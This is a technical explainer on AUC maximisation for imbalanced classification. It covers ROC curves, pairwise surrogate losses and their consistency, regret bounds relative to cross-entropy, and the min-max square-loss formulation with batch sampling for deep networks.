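# AUC maximisation for imbalanced classification, and how it fails under noisy labels and distribution shift

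## What AUC measures and why it is used when positives are rare

AUC maximisation is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, so that it ranks members of one class ahead of members of the other. People use it mostly when one class is rare, such as cancers among screening images or fraudulent payments among card transactions. By convention the rare class is called "positive" and the other "negative", and the share of positives in a population or dataset is its prevalence, p. A typical example is a 2020 contest on recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. Yang reports in *Deep AUC Maximization and Applications in Medical Image Classification* that 584 of the 33,126 images in its training set showed a malignant melanoma, a prevalence of about 1.8%.

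Most classifiers use a score function f to assign each input x a real number f(x), where a higher score means that x is more likely to be positive. The classifier labels x positive if f(x) is above a threshold t. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of positives that score above t, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. Lowering t either raises these rates or leaves them unchanged.

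The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as t moves from the highest score to the lowest. The name comes from radar, and the method goes back to work begun in 1941 for operators of military radar receivers, according to the survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Yang and Ying, 2022). AUC is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for scores that carry no information about the class.

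### The area as a probability about pairs

Suppose a dataset has three positives, with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negatives, with scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold drops from above 0.9, the ROC curve rises by 1/3 for each positive the threshold passes and moves right by 1/4 for each negative, so it goes up, up, right, up, right, right, right. One of the rightward steps is at height 2/3 and the other three are at height 1, so the area under the curve is 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 11/12, or about 0.917.

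There is a shorter way to the same number. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs, and in eleven of them the positive has the higher score. Only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 is out of order. The two calculations agree because each rightward step belongs to one negative, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of positives that outscore it. In general, for a random positive $x_+$ and a random negative $x_-$,

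$$\mathrm{AUC}(f) = P\big(f(x_+) > f(x_-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(x_+) = f(x_-)\big).$$

AUC is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counting one half.

Statisticians already knew this quantity as the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, which tests whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the connection to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, crediting Green and Swets for interpreting the area as a probability and Bamber for the link to the Wilcoxon test. In their example, one reader rated CT images of 109 neurological patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". They scored each of the 2,958 normal–abnormal pairs 1 if the abnormal image was rated higher, ½ if the ratings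 tied and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.893, exactly the area under the empirical curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, and the two differ because the coarse scale produces many ties. The equivalence holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions, which is a large part of why the measure spread so readily from radiology to machine learning.

### Accuracy, and what happens when prevalence changes

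Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the threshold. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that labels every input negative is 99% accurate but finds no positives. On the melanoma images, it would be 98.2% accurate. Its AUC would be 0.5, because every positive-negative pair is tied.

The trouble with accuracy goes beyond this degenerate case. Yang's slides show three lists of scores, each with three positives and each with two mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy is 0.92 for all three lists, but their AUCs are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.78, because the lists differ in how far down the ranking the mistakes lie. Cortes and Mohri (2003), in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, worked out how loose the relation is. Take m positives and n negatives, and fix the mistakes at x false positives and k − x false negatives. If all rankings consistent with those mistakes are equally likely,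 the average AUC is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{n} + \frac{k-x}{m}\right),$$

which is one minus the average of the two classes' error rates. Put in 10 positives, 990 negatives and 10 mistakes. If all the mistakes are false positives, the average AUC is 0.995. If all are missed positives, it is 0.5. Accuracy is 99% both times. Averaged over every way of making k mistakes, AUC does rise steadily with accuracy, and the two coincide when the classes are of equal size. But Cortes and Mohri also computed the spread around that average, and it is widest when the classes are most uneven and the errors most numerous.

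Another reason to use AUC when positives are rare is that changing the prevalence leaves the ROC curve unchanged, provided the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. This is because TPR involves only positives and FPR involves only negatives. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked this by simulation. They drew scores for 10,000 instances from fixed distributions, with ratios of positives to negatives of 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1, for three classifiers of different skill, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median AUC of each classifier stayed constant across the ratios.

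When prevalence changes in practice, the class distributions may not stay fixed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, describes a calculation over 200,000 loans in which the event rate changes because the same score comes to imply a different risk. Both class distributions then move, but in this case only slightly, and the attainable AUC changed by 0.0034. Other changes in the data can lower AUC by much more.

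### The best possible ranking

η(x) = P(positive | x) is the probability that an input x is positive. If exactly one of two randomly drawn inputs x and x′ is positive, the chance that it is x is proportional to η(x)(1 − η(x′)), and the chance that it is x′ is proportional to η(x′)(1 − η(x)). The difference is proportional to η(x) − η(x′), so the best ranking always puts the input with the larger η higher.

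So the best possible score function is η itself, or any strictly increasing function of it, as Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis explain in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. Their ranking risk is the probability that a scorer misorders two random examples. Its excess over the minimum is the expected value of |η(x) − η(x′)| over the pairs that the scorer orders differently from η, counting the other pairs as zero, so swapping two inputs with nearly equal probabilities adds little to the risk. Maximising AUC is equivalent to minimising this risk, since AUC = 1 − risk/(2p(1 − p)). *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that, by a standard argument from the theory of hypothesis tests, the ROC curve of an optimal scorer also lies on or above every other scorer's curve at every false positive rate.

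Cross-entropy (CE), the standard loss for classifiers, applies to one example at a time and is smallest when the model outputs η(x), the probability that x is positive. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, CE therefore already produces the best possible ranking. *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) shows that several seemingly different objectives from ranking and probability estimation share the same minimisers. This link holds even when positives are rare. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed, a change in prevalence multiplies the odds η/(1 − η) by the same constant for every input, which leaves the order unchanged. The case for training on AUC therefore has to rest on finite data, imperfect models and imperfect optimisation, where errors in estimating η may hurt the ranking.

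### What AUC leaves out

Take a screening test with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, which looks excellent on an ROC plot, and apply it at a prevalence of 0.1%. Among 100,000 people there are 100 positives, and the test finds 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is 90/1,089, or about 8%. In symbols,

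$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The ROC curve gives every quantity in this formula except p. In an example from Richardson and colleagues, the same point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when the ratio of positives to negatives is 1:9 and 0.39 when it is 1:99.

For this reason, many practitioners plot precision against recall instead and summarise the curve by its area (AUPRC) or the closely related average precision. A random scorer's average precision equals the prevalence, so the scale differs between datasets. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis systems, simulates a low-prevalence problem in which AUC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* makes the general case for this choice, which has become common advice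 for imbalanced data.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that advice. They show that both areas fall as the false positive rates measured at the scores of the positives rise. AUC weights those rates equally, while AUPRC divides each by the share of all inputs that score above the same point, so errors near the top of the list count for more. Correcting the order of two neighbouring examples raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more the higher they are. Whether that is desirable depends on what the scores are for, not on imbalance alone. A team that can investigate only the top fifty alerts may care more about the top of the list, while a clinic worried about missed cases may care more about positives near the bottom. Emphasising the top can also favour one group over another. In simulations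 with two groups, one at 5% prevalence and one at 1%, selecting models by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in one version ranking within the other group got worse.

Partial AUC measures only part of the area under the ROC curve, usually the part at low false positive rates. Limiting FPR to at most β means comparing each positive with only the highest-scoring fraction β of the negatives. In the seven-example dataset, β = 0.25 leaves only the negative with a score of 0.6. Two of the three positives score higher, so the partial AUC, rescaled so that a perfect ranking has the value 1, is 0.67, compared with a full AUC of 0.917. Yang and Ying define a two-way version that also sets a minimum TPR, so it compares only the lowest-scoring positives with the highest-scoring negatives. In simulations by Richardson and colleagues, full AUC did not distinguish two classifiers because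 their ROC curves crossed. Partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.1 did distinguish them, and unlike AUPRC it stayed constant as the class ratio changed.

AUC also doesn't measure calibration. A scorer is calibrated if 30% of the inputs it scores 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves the order of every pair, and hence AUC; *proxymate* (2026) gives a two-line proof. Dividing all seven scores in the example by ten leaves AUC at 11/12, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches no positives. Anyone who needs a probability, or who must weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm, needs more than a high AUC, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues for medical users. If the scores are well ordered, rescaling them after training can fix their calibration, but no strictly increasing rescaling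 can fix a bad order.

### From a yardstick to a training objective

By the late 1990s machine-learning researchers were adopting AUC, and Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined it as a measure for comparing learning algorithms. Yang and Ying trace the earliest work on optimising it directly to 1999, when a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, was adapted to ordered categories. It had to handle a constraint for every pair, so the computation grew with the square of the number of examples.

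Cortes and Mohri argued for optimising AUC directly because classifiers with the same error rate can have noticeably different AUCs, so an algorithm that minimises the error rate may produce a poor AUC. They showed that RankBoost, an existing method that combines many weak rankings into a strong one, optimises exactly the AUC under certain conditions, and compared it with AUCsplit, an earlier algorithm that optimises AUC only locally. On the Pima dataset, with 768 examples, RankBoost reached an AUC of 84.8% against AUCsplit's 76.7%, though its accuracy was lower, 69.7% against 72.5%. On a yeast dataset its AUC was 78.5% against 73.3%, with an accuracy of only 45.3%. The datasets were small, and RankBoost's figures come from the boosting step with the best AUC, which somewhat overstates its performance. They also reported in their conclusion that AdaBoost, an ordinary boosting algorithm for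 classification, had much better error rates than RankBoost in separate experiments and came close to it on AUC. This weakens the general case for optimising AUC directly more than the other limitations do. Cortes and Mohri left the result largely unexplained, suggesting only that AdaBoost, like RankBoost, keeps equal total weight on positives and negatives as it trains.

Yan, Dodier, Mozer and Wolniewicz published the other founding paper in 2003. They showed that minimising cross-entropy or squared error does not necessarily maximise AUC, which is compatible with the shared optimum because real models rarely reach it. Instead, they trained on pairs of one positive and one negative. Gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps down the slope of a loss, cannot minimise the number of misordered pairs directly, because that number changes only in jumps as the scores change.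 They replaced it with a surrogate loss that has a slope. The loss is a hinge on the difference between the two scores in a pair, raised to a power greater than one, and it is zero once the positive scores higher by a large enough margin. Yang and Ying think this was probably the first use of gradient descent to maximise AUC.

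## Pairwise losses and how they divide the gradient among errors

The loss that Yan and colleagues introduced in 2003 belongs to a family whose members all depend on one number per pair. For a positive $x_i$ and a negative $x_j$, the pair margin is $m_{ij} = f(x_i) - f(x_j)$, and a negative margin is a ranking error. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the AUC risk is the average

$$1 - \mathrm{AUC}(f) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \ell_{01}(m_{ij}),$$

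where the 0-1 loss $\ell_{01}(m)$ is 1 for a negative margin, ½ for a tie and 0 for a positive margin.

This risk is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that are misordered, with ties counted as half. Gradient descent cannot minimise it because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope does not exist. In the seven-example dataset, the only misordered pair has a positive at 0.4 and a negative at 0.6, so the risk is 1/12. Raising the positive to 0.5 brings the pair closer to the right order but leaves the risk at 1/12. The risk drops to 1/24 when the two scores tie and to 0 once the positive is ahead. Methods that don't need a slope do little better in general. The risk is also non-convex, and Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, note that minimising it directly often leads to NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm solves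 efficiently in every case.

### Six surrogates and their weights

With a surrogate loss $\ell$ in place of $\ell_{01}$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} w(m_{ij})\,\big(\nabla f(x_j) - \nabla f(x_i)\big), \qquad w(m) = -\ell'(m),$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the response of the score of x to a small change in each of the model's parameters. A descent step goes against this gradient, so each pair pushes its positive up and its negative down with strength w(m). The choice of loss enters the formula only through w, which is why Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, compare losses by their weights.

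The table lists six common surrogates and their weights at four margins: a correctly ordered pair with a wide gap, a tie, a mild error and a severe error. Losses with a target margin use a target of 1.

| Loss | ℓ(m) | w(m) | m = 3 | m = 0 | m = −1 | m = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1 − m)² | 2(1 − m) | −4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, 0 if m > 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
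| Squared-hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2 max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 0.05 | 1 | 2.72 | 54.6 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | e^m/(1 + e^m)² | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, since multiplying a whole row by a constant has the same effect as changing the step size.

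The square loss has a negative weight at m = 3, so a descent step lowers the positive's score and raises the negative's, shrinking the margin of a correctly ordered pair toward 1. The loss at m = 3 is 4, the same as at m = −1, where the pair is in the wrong order. The square loss is still popular because it is the easiest of the six to compute without forming pairs.

The squared hinge loss gives pairs below the target the same weights as the square loss and gives pairs above it no weight. Chen and colleagues show that, of the five losses other than the sigmoid, only the squared hinge both ignores pairs past the target and gives errors weights that grow linearly with their severity. In their experiments with deep networks, it usually had the highest AUC of the five.

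The hinge loss gives equal weight to every pair whose margin is below the target. When all the pairs in a batch are below it, the sum in the gradient reduces to the average of $\nabla f$ over the negatives minus its average over the positives. The update then depends on which examples are positive and which are negative, but not on how the model ranks them. The seven-example dataset is such a batch, since its largest margin is 0.8, so hinge pushes all three positives up equally. Under squared-hinge, the push on a positive is 2(1 − f(x) + 0.3), where 0.3 is the mean score of the negatives. The positive at 0.4 therefore gets a push of 1.8 and the one at 0.9 a push of 0.8. Likewise, the negative at 0.6 is pushed down more than twice as hard as the negative at 0.1.

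The exponential loss concentrates much more weight on the worst-ranked pairs, so one extreme pair can dominate the update. If a batch held four separate pairs with the margins in the table, the pair at −4 would carry 94% of the total weight, against 63% for squared-hinge, 43% for logistic and 33% for hinge. The logistic weight levels off at 1, so a pair at −10 counts barely more than a pair at −4.

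With the sigmoid loss, the pair at −4 has only 3.5% of the weight. The sigmoid is a smoothed 0-1 loss, steepest near zero, where a small change in the scores can reverse the order of a pair. It is also the only symmetric loss of the six, with ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equal to 1, so a severe error has the same weight as a correctly ordered pair with an equally large margin. The small gradient on severe errors can let them persist when the label is correct, but it is useful when the label is wrong.

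All of this depends on the scale of the scores. If the model outputs scores between 0 and 1, every margin lies between −1 and 1. The square and squared-hinge losses then coincide, hinge has a weight of 1 on nearly every pair, and the exponential weights range only from 0.37 to 2.72. The general forms that Yang and Ying list have an adjustable constant, which sets the target margin in the square and hinge losses and multiplies the margin in the other three. Changing the range of the scores without adjusting this constant in effect changes the loss.

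### Consistency, and why the hinge loss fails it

A surrogate is worth minimising only if doing so also raises AUC. The standard test assumes unlimited data and lets f be any function. Under these assumptions, a surrogate is AUC-consistent if, for every data distribution, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives AUC to its maximum.

Gao and Zhou prove that a surrogate is AUC-consistent if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at m = 0. The logistic, exponential and squared-hinge losses all qualify. Suppose f minimises the surrogate risk. Then for any input x, the upward push on f(x) from pairs in which x is the positive must balance the downward push from pairs in which x is the negative. If two inputs have the same score but different probabilities η of being positive, their margins against every other input are the same, and so are the weights.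 But the input with the larger η is the positive more often and the negative less often, so it gets a stronger push up and a weaker push down. The pushes cannot balance for both inputs, so their scores must differ. A similar argument, using convexity, shows that the input with the larger η cannot have the lower score.

This argument fails for the hinge loss because its weight jumps from 1 to 0 at the corner m = 1. A pair at the corner can therefore stay there under a range of opposing gradients. For example, if three equally common inputs, A, B and C, are positive with probability 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5, the best ranking is C, then B, then A. But the hinge risk is smallest when A and B both score 0 and C scores 1.

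Suppose we raise B by a small amount ε to break its tie with A. In pairs of A and B, B is the positive with relative frequency 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and A is the positive with relative frequency 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the loss from these pairs falls by 0.05ε. If C stays where it is, its margin over B drops below 1, and the loss from pairs of B and C rises by 0.25ε. If C rises with B, its lead over A widens, and the loss from pairs in which A is the positive and C the negative, with frequency 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, rises by 0.10ε. The total loss goes up either way, so A and B stay tied. The AUC is 0.641, and the best possible is 0.654.

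Gao and Zhou's proof uses three inputs arranged in this way. They attribute the failure to margins being differences between scores. The best hinge margin for any single pair of inputs is exactly 1, but three scores cannot all be 1 apart, so some pairs must miss their best margin. With the logistic loss, the best margin for a pair is the difference between the inputs' log-odds, ln(η/(1 − η)), so setting f equal to the log-odds gives every pair its best margin. In the example, this puts B 0.29 above A and C 1.10 above B.

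Hinge loss's inconsistency has limited practical effect. Rounding off the corner of the loss over any interval, however narrow, restores consistency. Hinge loss is also safe if a given input always has the same label. Gao and Zhou show that the shortfall in AUC is then never larger than the excess hinge risk.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and Ying's survey describes it as necessary. The square loss violates it by rising again beyond m = 1, yet it is consistent. Setting its derivative to zero gives the solution

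$$f(x) = a + (2 - d)\,r(x),$$

where a is a constant, r(x) is the probability that x is positive once the two classes are rebalanced to equal size, and d is the gap between the mean scores of the classes. At the minimum, d is at most 1. So f increases with r, which in turn increases with η, and the ranking is the best possible. The sigmoid loss is not convex, but Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that it is consistent too.

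The condition should also require the loss to have a lower bound. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) study GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for training language models to reason, which samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more probable. They show that its gradient matches that of a pairwise AUC objective in which correct answers are the positives, the score is the average log-probability per token, and the loss is ℓ(m) = −m, which gives every pair a weight of 1 whatever its margin. This loss is convex, differentiable and decreasing, so it meets the condition as stated, but Wang and colleagues are right to call it inconsistent. It has no lower bound, so the minimiser that Gao and Zhou's proof starts from does not exist. If scores must stay between −1 and 1, the best solution gives a score of 1 to every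 input that is more common among positives than among negatives and −1 to the rest, so all inputs within each group are tied.

In their experiments, the AUC of the model's confidence fell during GRPO training while accuracy rose. Replacing the linear loss with the logistic one improved that AUC by up to 15%, and accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's. Their method also discards suspect answers, such as correct ones that look like lucky guesses, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the loss.

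### Single examples can do the same

The log-odds function also minimises ordinary cross-entropy, which applies the logistic loss to one example at a time, so in the ideal case training on pairs has no advantage.

Theorists have also worked out how far the ranking can fall short when cross-entropy is not quite at its minimum. The regret of a score function is the difference between its risk and the lowest possible risk. Kotlowski and colleagues showed in 2011 that the AUC regret is at most twice the square root of the regret in balanced cross-entropy, which gives each class half of the total weight. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, objected that the balanced loss depends on the prevalence p, which the learner does not know exactly, and proved a bound for ordinary losses. The proof has two steps. If a model estimates η(x) by $\hat\eta(x)$,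 its AUC regret is at most the average of $|\hat\eta(x) - \eta(x)|$ divided by p(1 − p). Cross-entropy regret, for its part, is at least twice the average squared error in $\hat\eta$. Together these give

$$\mathrm{AUC}^* - \mathrm{AUC}(f) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)}\sqrt{\text{CE regret}},$$

where AUC\* is the best possible AUC. Similar bounds hold for the exponential and squared losses on single examples.

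The factor p(1 − p) makes this guarantee weak when positives are rare. To ensure an AUC within 0.01 of the best, the CE regret must be below about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ at a prevalence of 50%, and below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 1%, which is some 640 times smaller. The factor appears because AUC averages only over positive-negative pairs, which become scarce as p falls. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) relates exponential and logistic regret to a ranking loss that is not normalised for this scarcity, and so differs from the usual one by a factor of p(1 − p). Gao and Zhou's bound for the pairwise logistic loss has no such factor, and neither does the bound for balanced cross-entropy. All these bounds are upper limits on the loss in AUC, so they don't show whether cross-entropy actually ranks worse on imbalanced data. Where they do favour pairwise losses, reweighting the classes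 removes the difference.

The equivalence also helps explain why AdaBoost came close to RankBoost on AUC in Cortes and Mohri's experiments. AdaBoost minimises the exponential loss on single examples, and RankBoost minimises it on pairs. Gao and Zhou prove that a score function that nearly minimises either loss also nearly minimises the other, provided that the pairwise scorer is given a suitable threshold for classification. With unlimited data, both algorithms therefore optimise both accuracy and AUC. Rudin and Schapire showed in 2009 that the two are equivalent on a finite training set if the positive and negative classes contribute equally, which fits Cortes and Mohri's guess about equal class weights.

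Not every loss on single examples has this property. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain that with the hinge or sigmoid loss, the best score for an input depends only on whether η(x) is above or below one half, so all the inputs on one side can end up tied. Applying the sigmoid loss to pairs avoids this. Because the loss is symmetric, the expected loss on a pair of inputs x and x′ is, up to constants, (η(x) − η(x′)) ℓ(f(x) − f(x′)). Minimising it requires f to order every pair with different η correctly, which gives the whole ranking. Pairs therefore have an advantage even with unlimited data, but only over losses that discard the probabilities, which cross-entropy does not.

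### Where an advantage could come from

Against cross-entropy, that leaves limited data, restricted models and optimisation.

When data is limited, the number of pairs overstates how much information the dataset contains. Ten positives and 990 negatives make 9,900 pairs, but these include only ten distinct examples of the rare class, each appearing in 990 pairs. However, adding a constant to every score doesn't change any pair's margin, so a model trained with a pairwise loss doesn't have to learn the overall level of the probabilities, which AUC ignores anyway.

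The same difference affects optimisation. Suppose all 1,000 scores start at 0. Under cross-entropy every example has a weight of one half, so the 990 negatives push scores down with a total strength of 495 and the 10 positives push up with a total of 5. The first steps mostly lower all the scores together, which does not improve the ranking. In a pairwise loss the two totals are equal at every step, because each pair pushes one score up and another down by the same amount. Each positive then counts for as much as 99 negatives. Balanced cross-entropy also starts with equal totals, and ordinary cross-entropy reaches them by the end of training if the model has a free intercept, a constant added to every score. Any benefit from equal totals therefore comes from the path that training takes, and a comparison with unweighted cross-entropy alone may attribute to the pairwise loss a benefit that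 is due to class weighting.

Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026) test an extreme case of a restricted model in *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*. They build scorecards like those doctors use, which add up small whole numbers based on the answers to a few questions. Such a model cannot come close to η(x) on most problems. They train it with the pairwise hinge loss, which for linear models gives the tightest concave lower bound on AUC, and compare it with four versions of logistic regression with coefficients rounded to whole numbers after training. The pairwise scorecards had the best average AUC on three of four datasets: 0.619 against 0.594 for the best logistic method on survival after lung surgery, 0.987 against 0.976 on poisonous mushrooms, and 0.856 against 0.837 on income.

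Part of that lead comes from choosing whole-number coefficients during training, which the logistic baselines did not do. When Shiina and colleagues also rounded the pairwise model's coefficients after training, its averages were 0.616, 0.982 and 0.840. Its advantage on income almost disappears, and its advantage on surgery is smaller than the typical standard error over the five random splits. RiskSLIM, an existing method that minimises the logistic loss directly over whole-number coefficients, would have been a fairer baseline, but it was not included.

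On the fourth dataset, which covers bank customers who might open a term deposit, the best logistic method scored higher, at 0.686 to 0.634. Shiina and colleagues attribute this to the small training sample. Their solver needs a separate variable for every pair, so they trained the pairwise models on 300 randomly chosen customers, which gave roughly 9,000 pairs instead of the about 131 million in the full training set.

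## From pairs to single examples: the min-max form and the AUC margin loss

Most pairwise methods have a milder version of the problem that Shiina and colleagues' solver had, because the number of pairs is the product of the two class sizes. The 584 melanomas and 32,542 other images in the 2020 contest make 19 million pairs. In *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays. On average, about 20% are positive for a given disease, which makes roughly 8 billion pairs.

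Pairwise losses are hard to optimise mainly because the gradient for one example depends on the scores of all the examples in the other class, and those scores change with every update. Cross-entropy has no such dependence, so it can be trained on small random batches. The number of pairs is a smaller problem, since subtracting one score from another takes almost no computation and a model has to score each image only once per pass, however many pairs it belongs to. In 2004, Herschtal and Raskutti tried pairing each negative with only one positive, but Yang and Ying note that this can do poorly when the examples within a class vary a lot.

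### Buffers and running averages

The problem is worst in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the model cannot go back to old ones. Zhao, Hoi, Jin and Yang proposed the first online method for AUC in 2011. It keeps a buffer of past examples for each class, pairs each new example with every example in the opposite buffer, and takes a gradient step. The buffers are filled by reservoir sampling. Once a buffer of size B is full, the t-th example of its class enters with probability B/t and replaces a random occupant, so the buffer remains a uniform sample of all examples of that class seen so far.

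A small buffer gives noisy gradients, but the theoretical guarantee gets worse as the buffer grows. Zhao and colleagues found that the best size is about the square root of the number of examples seen, so a million negatives would need a buffer of a thousand. Using a buffer that size takes little computation for a linear model. A deep network would have to rescore the buffer with its current parameters at every step, and Yuan and colleagues point out that an earlier attempt to do this with mammograms used only a few thousand images.

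Gao, Jin, Zhu and Zhou dropped the buffer in 2013 by using the square loss. For a linear model f(x) = θ·x, the average square loss of a new positive x against all earlier negatives is exactly

$$\big(1 - \theta\cdot(x - \bar{x})\big)^2 + \theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those negatives. The method stores these two summaries per class and updates them as examples arrive. But the covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of input features. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 2.5 billion entries. A deep network also builds its own features, which change during training, so stored summaries of them would go out of date.

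### The min-max form

Ying, Wen and Lyu removed the covariance matrix in 2016 by summarising the scores instead of the inputs. Let a be the mean score of the positives and b the mean score of the negatives. For any positive-negative pair,

$$1 - f(x_+) + f(x_-) = (1 - a + b) - \big(f(x_+) - a\big) + \big(f(x_-) - b\big).$$

The first bracket is a constant. The other two average to zero, and they are independent because the positive and the negative are separate draws. When we square the sum and take the average, all the cross terms therefore vanish:

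$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - f(x_+) + f(x_-))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}_+ + \mathrm{Var}_- + (1 - a + b)^2,$$

where Var₊ and Var₋ are the variances of the scores within each class. In the seven-example dataset, the positives have mean 0.7 and variance 0.047, and the negatives have mean 0.3 and variance 0.035. The gap between the means is 0.4, so the last term is 0.36 and the total is 0.442. Averaging the square loss over all twelve pairs gives the same number.

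The pairs are gone, but each term still has a class average inside a square. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of that average, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Two identities get around this. The variance of the positive scores is the smallest value that the average of (f(x) − a)² can take when a is free to vary, so a can be an ordinary parameter that training adjusts, and likewise b. And any square can be written as a maximum,

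$$s^2 = \max_{\alpha}\,(2\alpha s - \alpha^2),$$

which is reached at α = s. With s = 1 − a + b, the class means now appear only multiplied by α, with no square around them. Multiplying everything by p(1 − p) turns averages over each class into one average over all examples. The loss for a single example is then

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} (1-p)\big[(f(x)-a)^2 - 2\alpha f(x)\big] + p(1-p)(2\alpha - \alpha^2) & \text{if } x \text{ is positive,}\\[4pt] p\big[(f(x)-b)^2 + 2\alpha f(x)\big] + p(1-p)(2\alpha - \alpha^2) & \text{if } x \text{ is negative.}\end{cases}$$

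Minimising the average of F over the model's parameters, a and b while maximising it over α is equivalent to minimising the pairwise square loss. The training loop is short:

1. Draw an example, or a small batch, and compute its scores.
2. Move the model's parameters, a and b one step down the gradient of F.
3. Move α one step up the gradient of F.

Besides the model, the loop stores three numbers. Ying, Wen and Lyu showed that for linear models the error after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and two later papers improved this to roughly 1/T.

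The gradient of F with respect to the score is 2(1 − p)(f(x) − a − α) for a positive and 2p(f(x) − b + α) for a negative. At the optimal values of a, b and α, these become 2(1 − p)(f(x) − (1 + b)) and 2p(f(x) − (a − 1)). The AUC square loss therefore amounts to a regression with moving targets, which are one unit above the mean negative score for each positive and one unit below the mean positive score for each negative. The factors 1 − p and p are the class weighting built into every pairwise loss.

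### Deep networks and batches without positives

*Stochastic AUC Maximization with Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2019) replaced the linear model with a deep network. The problem is no longer convex in the model's parameters, but it is still concave in α, so the maximisation over α stays easy. The algorithm runs in stages. Within each stage, a penalty keeps the parameters near the average solution of the previous stage. The step size falls by a constant factor from one stage to the next, as in much ordinary network training.

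For their convergence proof, Liu and colleagues assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the loss and its global minimum. Training then can't get stuck where the gradient vanishes but the loss is still high. Under this assumption the algorithm gets within ε of the minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε³ for an existing general-purpose method. They prove the condition for a network with one hidden layer and assume it for deeper ones. The condition they prove is weaker when positives are rare, because its constant of proportionality contains the square of the smaller class's share. Going from 50% to 1% prevalence can shrink that constant by a factor of up to 2,500.

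At 1% prevalence, a random batch of 128 examples contains no positives about 28% of the time, and such a batch gives no information about the mean positive score. The usual remedy is to put a set number of positives in each batch. The sampler keeps a shuffled list for each class, takes, say, 64 examples from each, and reshuffles the list of positives whenever it runs out. The p in the formula for F must then be the share of positives in the batch. If it stays at 1% while half the batch is positive, the positives get 99 times too much weight.

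A drawback of fixed sampling is that it repeats the positives. On the melanoma data, with half of each batch positive, each positive would appear about 56 times in one pass through the negatives. Random crops and flips make the copies differ, but they do not add new patients.

Fixed sampling also reduces the need for the min-max form. A batch with 64 examples of each class contains 4,096 positive-negative pairs, and the average of any pairwise loss over them is an unbiased estimate of its average over all such pairs in the dataset. A deep network can therefore train directly on the pairwise logistic or squared-hinge loss, without auxiliary variables. The min-max form keeps its advantage when examples arrive one by one or, as Yang and Ying point out, when the data are spread over many machines.

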